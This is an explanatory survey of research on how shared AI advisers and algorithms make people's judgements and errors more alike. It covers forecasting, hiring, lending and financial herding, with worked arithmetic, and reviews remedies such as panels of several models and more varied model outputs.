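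Whichever of the three chatbots they talked to, participants gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with people who read the fixed text, and it had almost vanished by the next dilemma. Participants' advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in participants' values or advice. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

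A common shift in values can make decisions more alike even if people's values remain just as varied. Suppose that half of a large group would take a better job in another city, and that the weight group members give to their careers is normally distributed. If everyone gives their career 0.4 standard deviations more weight, 66% will take the job, and the chance that two randomly chosen people make the same decision will rise from 50% to 55%.

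How long such shifts last may depend on whether the chatbot is meant to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to one chatbot designed to change their moral judgements and another that wasn't. The persuasive chatbot's effects were still present two weeks later, while the neutral one had none. The researchers chose the direction of persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show which way ordinary chatbots would shift people's judgements.

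### Forecasters after ChatGPT

Experiments usually last an hour or less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for signs of AI's influence outside the laboratory, on the forecasting website Metaculus. Its users estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast.

Spiro first gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had already resolved. He calculated each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The correlation hardly changed when he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, a range he takes from research published in 2014.

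The comparison is inexact because the human figures come from other tasks. On yes-or-no questions, any two forecasters tend to have correlated errors. Suppose one gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 50%, using completely separate information. If the event doesn't happen, their errors are +0.6 and +0.5. If it does, their errors are −0.4 and −0.5. Both errors have the same sign either way, because nobody could have known the outcome for certain.

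If this shared bad luck has variance L, and each forecaster's own misjudgements add an independent variance M, then:

correlation = L / (L + M)

The community forecast's average squared error was 0.084. If all of that was bad luck, and the models' errors had a total variance of about 0.16, luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. The actual correlation was 0.77, so the models probably share some misjudgements as well. A fair comparison with people would measure how individual Metaculus forecasters' errors correlate on the same 568 questions. That correlation would almost certainly be above zero too, because luck affects everyone who forecasts the same question.

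Spiro then tested whether the community had moved towards the models' answers. He used 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. Forecasts did move in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth. He therefore separated the two influences:

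change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The last coefficient means that when the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the community's, the community's forecast rose by an extra half a percentage point. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The data are compatible with anything from a slight shift away from the models to a shift towards them about three times as large as the estimate.

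The timing further weakens the test. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have been consulting it regularly and the three models that Spiro used didn't exist yet. The community forecast is also a median, so it might not shift if a minority of forecasters copied an AI.

Spiro found no change in the variance of the community forecasts either (p = 0.94). However, this variance measures how much the forecasts differ from question to question, not whether the individual forecasters came to agree with each other.

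In a third study, Spiro divided 259 questions into five subjects and calculated how much the models and the community overestimated the chance of events in each. Their patterns of overestimation were very similar for questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was −0.28 for later questions. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases that people already had, and that forecasters may since have become wary of them.

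There is too little data to support much of this. Each correlation is calculated from five points, and the later figure for health comes from only six questions. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant. The early resemblance could also be due to chance outcomes that affected people and models alike. About three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier period, and if unusually few of the expected events in technology happened then, both would appear too optimistic about technology.

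Metaculus forecasters also have less reason than most people to copy a chatbot. The community's average squared error was about half that of Claude, the most accurate of the three models, and forecasters can look up their own past accuracy. The oven-maker's manager has probably never recorded a forecast of a foreign market, so she can't tell whether her judgement is better than the chatbot's.

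## When does a loss of diversity make decisions worse?

A shared AI adviser can make everyone who uses it more accurate and still make their combined judgement worse. People's errors get smaller but also more alike, so they cancel out less when someone combines the answers. The outcome depends on how accurate the advice is, how similar it makes people's errors, and whether anyone combines the answers.

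### Better individuals and a worse average

Suppose a trade association asks 100 managers to estimate the size of the Polish oven market and publishes the average. The managers have no shared tendency to guess too high or too low. Without AI, each manager's typical error is 10 million euros (a variance of 100), and any two managers' errors have a correlation of 0.1. The published average then has an expected squared error of 10.9, from the formula for the variance of an average.

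Now all 100 managers consult the same chatbot, and each manager's error variance falls to 36. The effect on the error of their average depends on the new correlation between their errors.

| | Typical error of one manager (million euros) | Correlation | Squared error of the average | Typical error of the average (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| With the chatbot | 6 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 4.7 |
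| With the chatbot | 6 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.7 |

If the correlation between the managers' errors is 0.6, the squared error of their average doubles, even though every manager has become more accurate. At 0.2, the average also becomes more accurate. Its accuracy is unchanged at a correlation just under 0.30.

To see why, split each manager's error variance into a part that everyone shares and a part that is private to her:

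squared error of the average = shared variance + private variance / number of people

Without AI, the shared part is 10 and the private part is 90. Averaging 100 estimates cuts the private part to 0.9 but leaves the shared part unchanged. With the chatbot and a correlation of 0.6, the private part falls to 14.4 but the shared part rises to 21.6. Averaging would have removed almost all of the private error anyway, so the chatbot's main effect on the average is to add shared error.

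Smaller groups therefore have less to lose from reduced diversity. With the same variances and correlations, using the chatbot makes the average forecast of up to six managers more accurate, even at a correlation of 0.6, but makes the average of seven or more less accurate. So three directors who share a chatbot may make better forecasts together, while a market with thousands of traders makes worse ones.

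A correlation of 0.6 could easily arise, for example if the chatbot's typical error were about 7.5 million euros, its errors were unrelated to the managers', and each manager gave its estimate a weight of 0.6. The correlation would be 0.2 if the chatbot's typical error were 4.6 million euros and each manager gave its estimate a weight of 0.43. So a more accurate chatbot can help both the individuals and the group, provided people still give some weight to their own judgement.

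None of the managers would notice that the average had become less accurate. If the oven-maker's manager compared her estimates with actual sales, she would rightly conclude that the chatbot helps her, and she would have no reason to give it up just to improve the association's average.

### When competitors share a ranking

Firms that compete for the same people or customers affect each other more directly. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a mathematical model of hiring to show that two firms can both be worse off because each has adopted a better tool.

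In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

This example uses invented values and one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. Three engineers would be worth 200,000 euros, 100,000 euros and nothing to whichever firm hired them. A firm's own ranking puts the best engineer first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 59% of the time. The table shows the expected value of the new engineer to the manager's firm, in thousands of euros.

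| Her firm's ranking | Her rival's ranking | If her firm hires first | If her firm hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 142.9 | 105.4 | 124.1 |
| Shared | Own | 146.6 | 107.8 | 127.2 |
| Own | Shared | 142.9 | 103.2 | 123.0 |
| Shared | Shared | 146.6 | 100.0 | 123.3 |

She does better with the shared ranking whether her rival uses its own ranking (127.2 against 124.1) or the shared one (123.3 against 123.0). The same is true for her rival, so both use the shared ranking and each expects 123.3. Each would have expected 124.1 if both had used their own rankings.

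The firm that hires second bears the loss. When both firms use the same ranking, the second firm gets the engineer ranked second. If the ranking wrongly puts the best engineer last, both firms miss her, whereas a second firm with its own ranking might still find her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a loss can occur whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either one is better, on average, than the candidate in second place on it. A committee that needs two people would then do well to hire its favourite, meet again the next day and rank the rest afresh.
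- The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best candidate behind.

The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking. If that ranking is no more accurate than the firm's own, the firm prefers its own, because independence is valuable. If the shared ranking is almost perfect, the firm prefers to share it. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so it would lose nothing by returning to its own ranking. It would then gain if its rival did the same, because the rival would become less accurate. Both firms would therefore be better off with their own rankings. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, even though both would still be better off with their own.

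So the loss occurs only when the shared ranking is somewhat better than the firms' own. If it is much better, sharing it is best for everyone. Whether the conditions hold also depends on what kinds of mistakes rankings contain. In the model used for the table, the conditions always hold. When the errors in candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that they hold for three candidates, but not for more. In another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm did better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

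The losses in their examples are also small. In one with three candidates, the firms lost about 4% of the value they could have had. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that competition limits the damage from monoculture. If every firm uses the same ranking of applicants, a firm that finds new information can hire good people the others have overlooked. They cite a result that when firms can choose their own tools, the outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a similar hiring market.

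Hedden and Raghavan add that human judgements aren't independent either. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, for example. If two firms' recruiters would have overlooked the same engineer anyway, the firms lose less by sharing an algorithm.

### People whom everyone rejects

Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation, meaning the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. Their measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

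homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if failures were independent

If three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject the same applicant 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the actual rate is 4%, the score is 5, because 4% is five times 0.8%.

Some applicants are hard for any system to judge, so the score can exceed 1 even when the lenders' systems have nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared groups of models that differed in how much they shared.

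In one set of experiments, researchers trained simple models on German credit records and US census data for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models in some groups all learned from the same people's records, while those in other groups each learned from a separate sample of the data. Sharing records generally increased homogenisation, with exceptions in the census data. The models' error rates were almost identical either way, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

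The results for shared models were mixed. Developers often build several systems on one large model that somebody else has trained. Bommasani and colleagues expected this to increase homogenisation. But when they built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the systems trained from scratch failed the same people more often than those built on a shared model. They suggest that the shared model had learned from a far wider range of images, which kept the systems built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

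How developers adapted the shared model also mattered. For both images and text, systems that left it unchanged and added a simple classifier on top had more homogeneous outcomes than systems that retrained all of it. These experiments show that two systems built on the same model don't necessarily fail the same people, although the models were small by today's standards and made predictions instead of giving advice.

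Rejection by everyone isn't always a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of someone who applies to work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. And when there are more applicants than jobs, some of them won't get one.

### How applicants can gain

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which many firms fill a fixed number of jobs, so the same number of people find work whether the firms share an algorithm or judge applicants independently. Sharing an algorithm changes who is hired and where they work.

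In the model, each firm makes offers to everyone whose score is above a cutoff. If the firms share one score, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets her first choice. If the firms score applicants independently, an applicant may get only one offer, from her tenth choice. On average, applicants end up with jobs they like more when the firms share an algorithm, as they did in Kim and colleagues' second hiring simulation.

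But some good applicants do worse when firms share a score. One unlucky error can shut a strong engineer out of every firm and give her place to a weaker one, whereas if the firms scored her independently, she would need only one of them to recognise her strengths. For applicants like her, a shared algorithm can improve the chance of getting their favourite job but reduce the chance of getting any job.

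Firms make worse hires when they all rely on the same scores than when each scores applicants independently. With independent scores, applicants are hired if their best score is high enough, and the best of many scores is surprisingly informative. For example, suppose one engineer's true score is 70, another's is 60, and each test has a typical error of 10. The better engineer will score higher on a single test about 76% of the time. If each takes 25 tests and only the best result counts, she will score higher about 92% of the time. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, independent firms hire almost exactly the best people, even though they don't share what they know.

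That result assumes that very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that when such errors are common, the highest scores mostly reflect error rather than ability, so independent firms hire almost at random. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shared algorithm spreads the same prejudice to every firm.

When organisations judge applicants independently, people who apply to many places have an advantage, because each application is another chance of a lucky score. A shared algorithm reduces that advantage. Peng and Garg point out that US students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private school.

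The argument doesn't apply to decisions without a fixed number of places. If twenty doctors ask the same AI model whether a patient's headaches need a scan, and it wrongly tells them all no, nothing ensures that any of them will order one anyway. Chatbots often advise on decisions like this, so Peng and Garg's model is less reassuring about advice than about hiring.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

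Hedden and Raghavan consider lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. People often learn whether an option is good only by trying it. If everyone follows the same advice, an option that does badly at first may never be tried again.

Suppose that Poland is the best new market for small oven-makers, but there is a 20% chance that the first few firms to try it do badly through bad luck. If all the firms ask one chatbot, which recommends whichever market has the best record so far, there is a 20% chance that the whole industry gives up on Poland. If the firms fall into five groups that don't share information, the chance that all five give up is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. An unlucky group will still miss out at first, but some other firms will almost certainly be selling ovens in Poland, and the unlucky firms can eventually find out.

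Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 choices between two options by people who always picked the one with the better record. The more separate groups they divided people into, the less often the combined results pointed to the wrong option. They also proved that, given enough time, separate groups are more likely than a single one to reveal which option is better.

In practice, several things encourage exploration. Search engines and film services deliberately show some less promising results to learn about them. Some users ignore recommendations or have unusual tastes, and a few enjoy taking risks. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so some must try less obvious candidates. All this makes a complete failure to explore less likely, but in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, independent judgement still did better than an equally good shared algorithm.

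### Where sameness is harmless or useful

Many questions have settled answers, such as which currency Poland uses or what voltage a bakery's sockets supply. Managers who all get the same correct answer to such a question lose no useful diversity, because a second opinion would add nothing. However, agreement between chatbots doesn't show that a question is settled, since they may have learned the same outdated rule.

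Sometimes people benefit from making the same choice, even if another choice would have been just as good. An oven is more useful if it fits the baking trays that other companies already make. Bakers would be better off if one chatbot recommended a slightly awkward tray size to everyone than if twenty chatbots recommended twenty different sizes. The same is true of file formats, safety labels and the date of a trade fair. The danger is that everyone settles on a poor standard and finds it hard to change.

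Fairness can also require consistency. Two bakers with the same fault in the same oven model should get the same answer about their warranty, whoever answers their call. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, because its ranking leads directly to the result. When many firms use different algorithms, the result depends on how all their rankings interact.

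Finally, the loss of accuracy in an average matters only if somebody uses the average. If each of the 100 managers acts on her own estimate and her decision doesn't affect the others, the fall in her typical error from 10 to 6 million euros is a gain with no offsetting loss. Someone choosing a treatment for her own back pain is in a similar position. She may still want another opinion to catch the chatbot's mistakes, but she isn't affected by whether strangers with back pain get the same advice.

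Decisions that look separate may still affect one another, though. If there is room in Poland for five new oven-makers and a chatbot correctly tells twenty firms that the market is attractive, all twenty may enter and lose money, even though the advice was right for each firm on its own. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to adjust for this. Pharmaceutical companies that shared an algorithm wouldn't all work on the compound it ranked highest, for instance, because only one of them could patent it. But firms can adjust only if they know, or guess, what their competitors have been told.

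### Taste and values

The arithmetic of averages applies to imperfect estimates of a true value, such as the size of the Polish market. Questions of taste have no correct answer. If three colleagues prefer an office at 19, 21 and 23 degrees, none of them is wrong, and the average isn't a better estimate of anything. A chatbot that persuades all three that 21 is ideal hasn't made them more accurate.

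People who accept a chatbot's recommended temperature without really changing their minds will be less comfortable at home, where they could have set any temperature they liked. They lose nothing if they now prefer the recommended temperature. If they share an office, they had to agree on one temperature anyway, and the chatbot may have helped them avoid an argument.

Variety in taste is also useful to other people, because someone who follows an unusual preference may discover a film or a recipe that many others enjoy. Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards, where nothing prevents every jury from honouring the same actor. Perhaps the best actor should win everything, if there is a fact about who was best, but spreading the prizes may do more good if a fifth award means less to the winner than a first. They also expect juries to seek some variety on their own, because few people would watch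 a ceremony whose winners they already knew.

Group decisions about values raise a different problem. When a town votes on whether to spend money on a park or a road, the result should reflect what its residents care about. If they all consult a chatbot that makes them care a little more about convenience, the vote will move towards the road, and counting more votes won't correct this. People can object that the chatbot has influenced them without good reason, but they can't show that it has made the vote less accurate, because there is no true answer to compare it with.

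Most real decisions depend on both values and facts. Even if a group's members all agree about how much risk to take, they can still benefit from independent estimates of, for example, sales in Poland.

### Similar models in financial markets

Financial markets combine several of these problems. Prices depend on many people's judgements, and each investor's decision affects the others. If 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling a particular bond today, and they decide independently, about ten will sell, and 25 will almost never sell on the same day. If all of them follow one model, none will sell on nine days out of ten, and all of them will sell on the tenth. The average number of sales is the same, but the price could collapse on the tenth day. The lower price may then lead the model to recommend selling something else. Economists call it herding when investors copy one another or move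 in parallel.

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely. They wrote for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. They ranked the difficulty of monitoring AI first, dependence on a few providers second, and the widespread use of similar models third. In their view, using similar models could lead firms to hold similar risks and amplify the market's reactions.

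Christine Lagarde, who heads both the board and the European Central Bank (ECB), repeated the warning in a speech, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock* describes a similar warning from the International Monetary Fund that comparable models could trigger simultaneous buying or selling.

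Other warnings concern dependence on the same suppliers, which can cause trouble even if firms' decisions differ. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB researchers, in work published in November 2026, concluded that banks relying on one technology can share its risks, even if one bank uses it to score loans and another to detect fraud. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also lists heavy reliance on a few providers as an operational risk.

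Some regulators worry more about other risks from AI than about herding. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that the international Financial Stability Board and regulators in the United States and Canada have each called AI a threat to financial stability. He lists high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cyber security as the reasons.

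These warnings are about what could happen, and none gives an example of a market crash or sell-off caused by similar AI models. One reason may be that few firms let AI trade by itself. Lagarde cited a survey in which only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Harm from herding could also be hard to recognise, since investors who read the same bad news will sell together whether or not they use AI.

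Shared dependence on the same models has already caused a disruption. Lagarde said that a US export-control order in June 2026 led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. The provider restored access to one of the models weeks later. The suspension affected many users at once, though it wasn't a case of herding.

A simulation in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, suggests that the risk of herding depends on the kind of AI. AI agents played investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Withdrawing makes sense if the economy is weak or if many others are about to withdraw. Some agents used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, and others were language models that reasoned about a written description of the situation.

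The Q-learning agents all withdrew their money, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which someone who gets a bad result from an option avoids that option and so never learns that the result was bad luck. The language models never withdrew when the economy was strong, but in middling conditions they struggled to coordinate and their withdrawals were hard to predict.

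In the simulation, the agents that coordinated best produced the worst runs on the fund. The language models' varied choices prevented needless runs in good times, but would also make it harder for a regulator to predict what investors will do when the economy weakens. The simulated agents made the decisions themselves, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about their savings can still ignore its advice.

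## Can several advisers or a different design restore diversity?

A remedy can widen the information behind one person's decision without making different people's decisions less alike. If the oven-maker's manager asks three chatbots about Poland instead of one, the second or third may catch a mistake. But if the other nineteen firms ask the same three, all twenty may still choose the same market. Giving each firm a differently instructed chatbot could keep their choices varied, although each manager would still have only one adviser.

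### Asking several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted another date. Each participant made 50 predictions of one type. For each one, they gave an initial answer, read the advice and the reasons for it, and then gave a final answer.

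The researchers varied the number of advisers for 260 of the participants. With three advisers instead of one, people were right about 74% of the time on the income task, up from 71%, and the median score on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no reliable difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task.

Participants responded strongly to how much the advisers agreed. The table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the majority of the panel switched to the majority's answer.

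| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three advisers, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five advisers, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five advisers, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A unanimous panel could lead people to abandon correct answers. When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had been right kept their answer 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented. The other tasks showed the same pattern. But because there were only two possible answers, the dissenting adviser always agreed with the participant. Participants may have resisted the majority because the dissent weakened the pressure to conform, or simply because an adviser agreed with them.

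Switching more often to a unanimous answer is also sensible if unanimous panels are usually right, and in this experiment they often were. People became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a 2–1 split. After a 3–2 split, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and Tsuchiya and Baba think the conflicting advice confused participants.

The advisers in this experiment were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions, such as whether someone works more than 40 hours a week. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and the researchers chose trees that differed in which cases they got right. GPT-4o only put the trees' reasons into words. Commercial chatbots make many of the same errors as one another, so the experiment doesn't show that asking three of them would help as much.

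Unanimity is also weaker evidence when advisers are alike. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 37% of questions (0.7³ + 0.3³), and when they agree, they are wrong about 7% of the time. Now suppose they give one shared answer to 70% of the questions and answer the rest independently, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.7. They then agree on 81% of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong 27% of the time. A user who sees only that all three agree can't tell whether their errors are independent or correlated.

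In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to accept a chatbot's correct answer when another AI source confirmed it. This made them more accurate, but a second model similar to the chatbot could confirm a wrong answer just as convincingly. People who thought a question would be hard for the chatbot also tended to reject correct answers, so a user's doubts may be a poor guide to when she needs a second opinion.

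### Giving AIs different roles

Several assistants may be more useful if they do different jobs. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics and writing.

In the mathematics experiment, 315 people practised two problems and then solved two similar ones without help. During practice, some had a tutor, some had two "peers", some had all three, and some had no AI. GPT-5.2 was used for the tutor and both peers. Participants knew that one peer tended to make arithmetic errors and the other to misunderstand concepts.

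On the final problems, people who had practised without AI were right about 42% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had the peers, 59% for those who had the tutor and 65% for those who had both. The tutor clearly helped, but the extra 6 percentage points from adding peers to the tutor could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The researchers had wanted about 600 valid participants, but nearly half of the people they recruited failed attention and authenticity checks.

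In the writing experiment, 247 people each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, with about five minutes for each. They wrote alone, with one model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), or with both. When people had both, each model had its own role. For argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
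|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in essay quality (on a five-point scale) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Similarity of ideas between writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

People with one assistant had significantly more similar ideas than people who wrote alone, while people with two did not. But the difference in similarity between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and the similarity scores were all close. The difference in quality between these two groups wasn't reliable either.

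With two assistants, more people felt overwhelmed or confused than with one, and people found the support less helpful. The experiment can't show whether the second model or the separate roles kept ideas more varied. A group using one model in both roles would have helped to separate these explanations.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) offers some evidence that giving AI different personas can help restore diversity. The researchers gave people plot ideas from AI personas with different characters. People who got one AI plot came up with more varied ideas of their own than people without AI. The difference was similar for people who got five plots, but it wasn't statistically significant. The researchers call this a proof of concept because the experiment was small.

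Roles might therefore reduce convergence between users. But these experiments concerned essays and plots, where variety is useful in itself, so they don't show that two assistants would give the manager more accurate information about Poland.

### Choosing models that fail differently

A firm that wants one model to check another needs two models that make different mistakes. It could compare their wrong answers on test questions, but it may not have suitable questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, from September 2026, offers a method that uses ordinary answers instead.

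The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then compressed the answers, much as a computer does when it makes a zip file. Compression saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. The distance between two texts is:

distance = (compressed size of both together − smaller compressed size) / larger compressed size

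Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately. If they share no patterns, they compress to 220 kilobytes together, and the distance is (220 − 100) / 120 = 1. If they compress to 150 kilobytes together, the distance is (150 − 100) / 120, or about 0.42.

Texts can also seem far apart because they use different characters, for example if one has more emoji. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the bytes (the units in which computers store text) within each answer and measured the distances again. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions predicted, which left the part that reflected the order of the bytes.

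On ten sets of test questions, models that were further apart by this adjusted distance shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets but clear on only four. A score for shared failure beyond chance fell by about half, from 0.167 in the closest group of model pairs to 0.086 in the most distant. Similarity of meaning alone hardly predicted shared failure.

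The shuffling step is essential. Without it, models that were further apart shared slightly more failures, so a firm that used only a compression program might pick the wrong pair. Even with shuffling, a correlation of −0.22 leaves most of the differences between pairs unexplained. The researchers also didn't test whether choosing distant models improves a group's answers or the decisions of people who read them.

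Choosing different models can't supply information that all of them lack. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this problem mathematically for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. They ask how often several models trained on the same data will all fail the same person.

Suppose one good borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group whose records look unlike anyone else's. A random sample of 1,000 records will contain nobody from that group 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained on a sample that is missing the group may reject its members, however many models the lenders train. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can prevent this kind of shared failure.

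Retraining on the same data can help if failures come from chance in the training process instead. Many training methods use random numbers, so two runs on identical data can produce models with different mistakes. For some of these methods, on most samples:

chance that all k models fail a person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one model fails her, and ρ is how often the prediction for her changes when the data change but the random numbers don't. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, the chance that three models all fail her is at most 0.8% (0.2³). So a method can still give useful variety between runs even if its predictions barely depend on the sample.

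A developer with a fixed amount of data could also train two models on separate halves. Each would be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data, but under some conditions the two would fail together less often than the single model would fail.

These theorems don't cover chatbots, but the manager faces the same difficulty. If no text available to any chatbot mentions that Polish bakeries lease their ovens, she won't learn it by consulting a fifth chatbot.

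### Getting more variety from one AI

A chatbot may be able to give several good answers and still give the same one every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of this to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. It describes a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, along with the probability of each, and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The manager could likewise ask for five ways to enter Poland.

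Verbalized sampling may increase diversity mainly because it asks for many answers, rather than because it asks for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers at once, using questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the valid ones after a plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. With the instructions arranged differently, the figures were 76% and 78%.

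Unusual requests can also make models' output more varied. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The models often repeated themselves on common topics and forms, but their variety approached that of human poets when the requests were especially unusual. The researchers recommend explicitly asking for something unique.

Developers can change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reset some of a chatbot's layers (the successive stages of its calculations) to their state before the later rounds of training. This made answers more varied while keeping them precise, and it still helped when the researchers added verbalized sampling. Other methods add random text to the prompt, use several languages or change how the model picks words. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that most evaluations test either variety or quality,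 although users need both.

These papers tested what models wrote but didn't measure what people decided after reading it. Leung and Urminsky's chatbot, which they instructed to cover several perspectives, changed users' beliefs, but they didn't measure decisions either. More options could help the manager, but they won't necessarily correct the chatbot's errors. If all five of its plans rest on the same mistaken estimate of the Polish market, she is still relying on a single source of information.

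Personalisation could keep users from all getting the same advice, but it can narrow what each of them sees, as it did with the agents that Matz and colleagues tested. Personalisation may work better if it includes what the user is missing, as with the message suggestions that took account of other people's opinions in Huq and colleagues' online discussions.

### Showing disagreement and sources

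Designers can also make a chatbot argue against its user. Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to challenge the majority view. According to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), this can improve decisions, but people often argue weakly for positions they don't hold. The paper also describes an experiment in which an AI played devil's advocate while groups made risk predictions. Under some conditions, the AI improved their decisions by leading them to examine the information more carefully.

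Assigned dissent mainly counters an adviser's tendency to agree with its user. If the manager tells a chatbot to attack her plan, it will produce objections whether the plan is good or bad, so she can learn only from their content. She also has to remember to ask for them. In a pilot study, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), different rules about using AI did not significantly change the variety of counterarguments people raised against their own positions.

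When AI advisers disagree without being told to, it can be a useful warning, but people may not act on it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that drew on different types of data, known as modalities, and showed some participants the separate judgement based on each type. Seeing the judgements agree made people follow the AI more, but seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions, even though the disagreement contained information about when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known what the disagreement meant.

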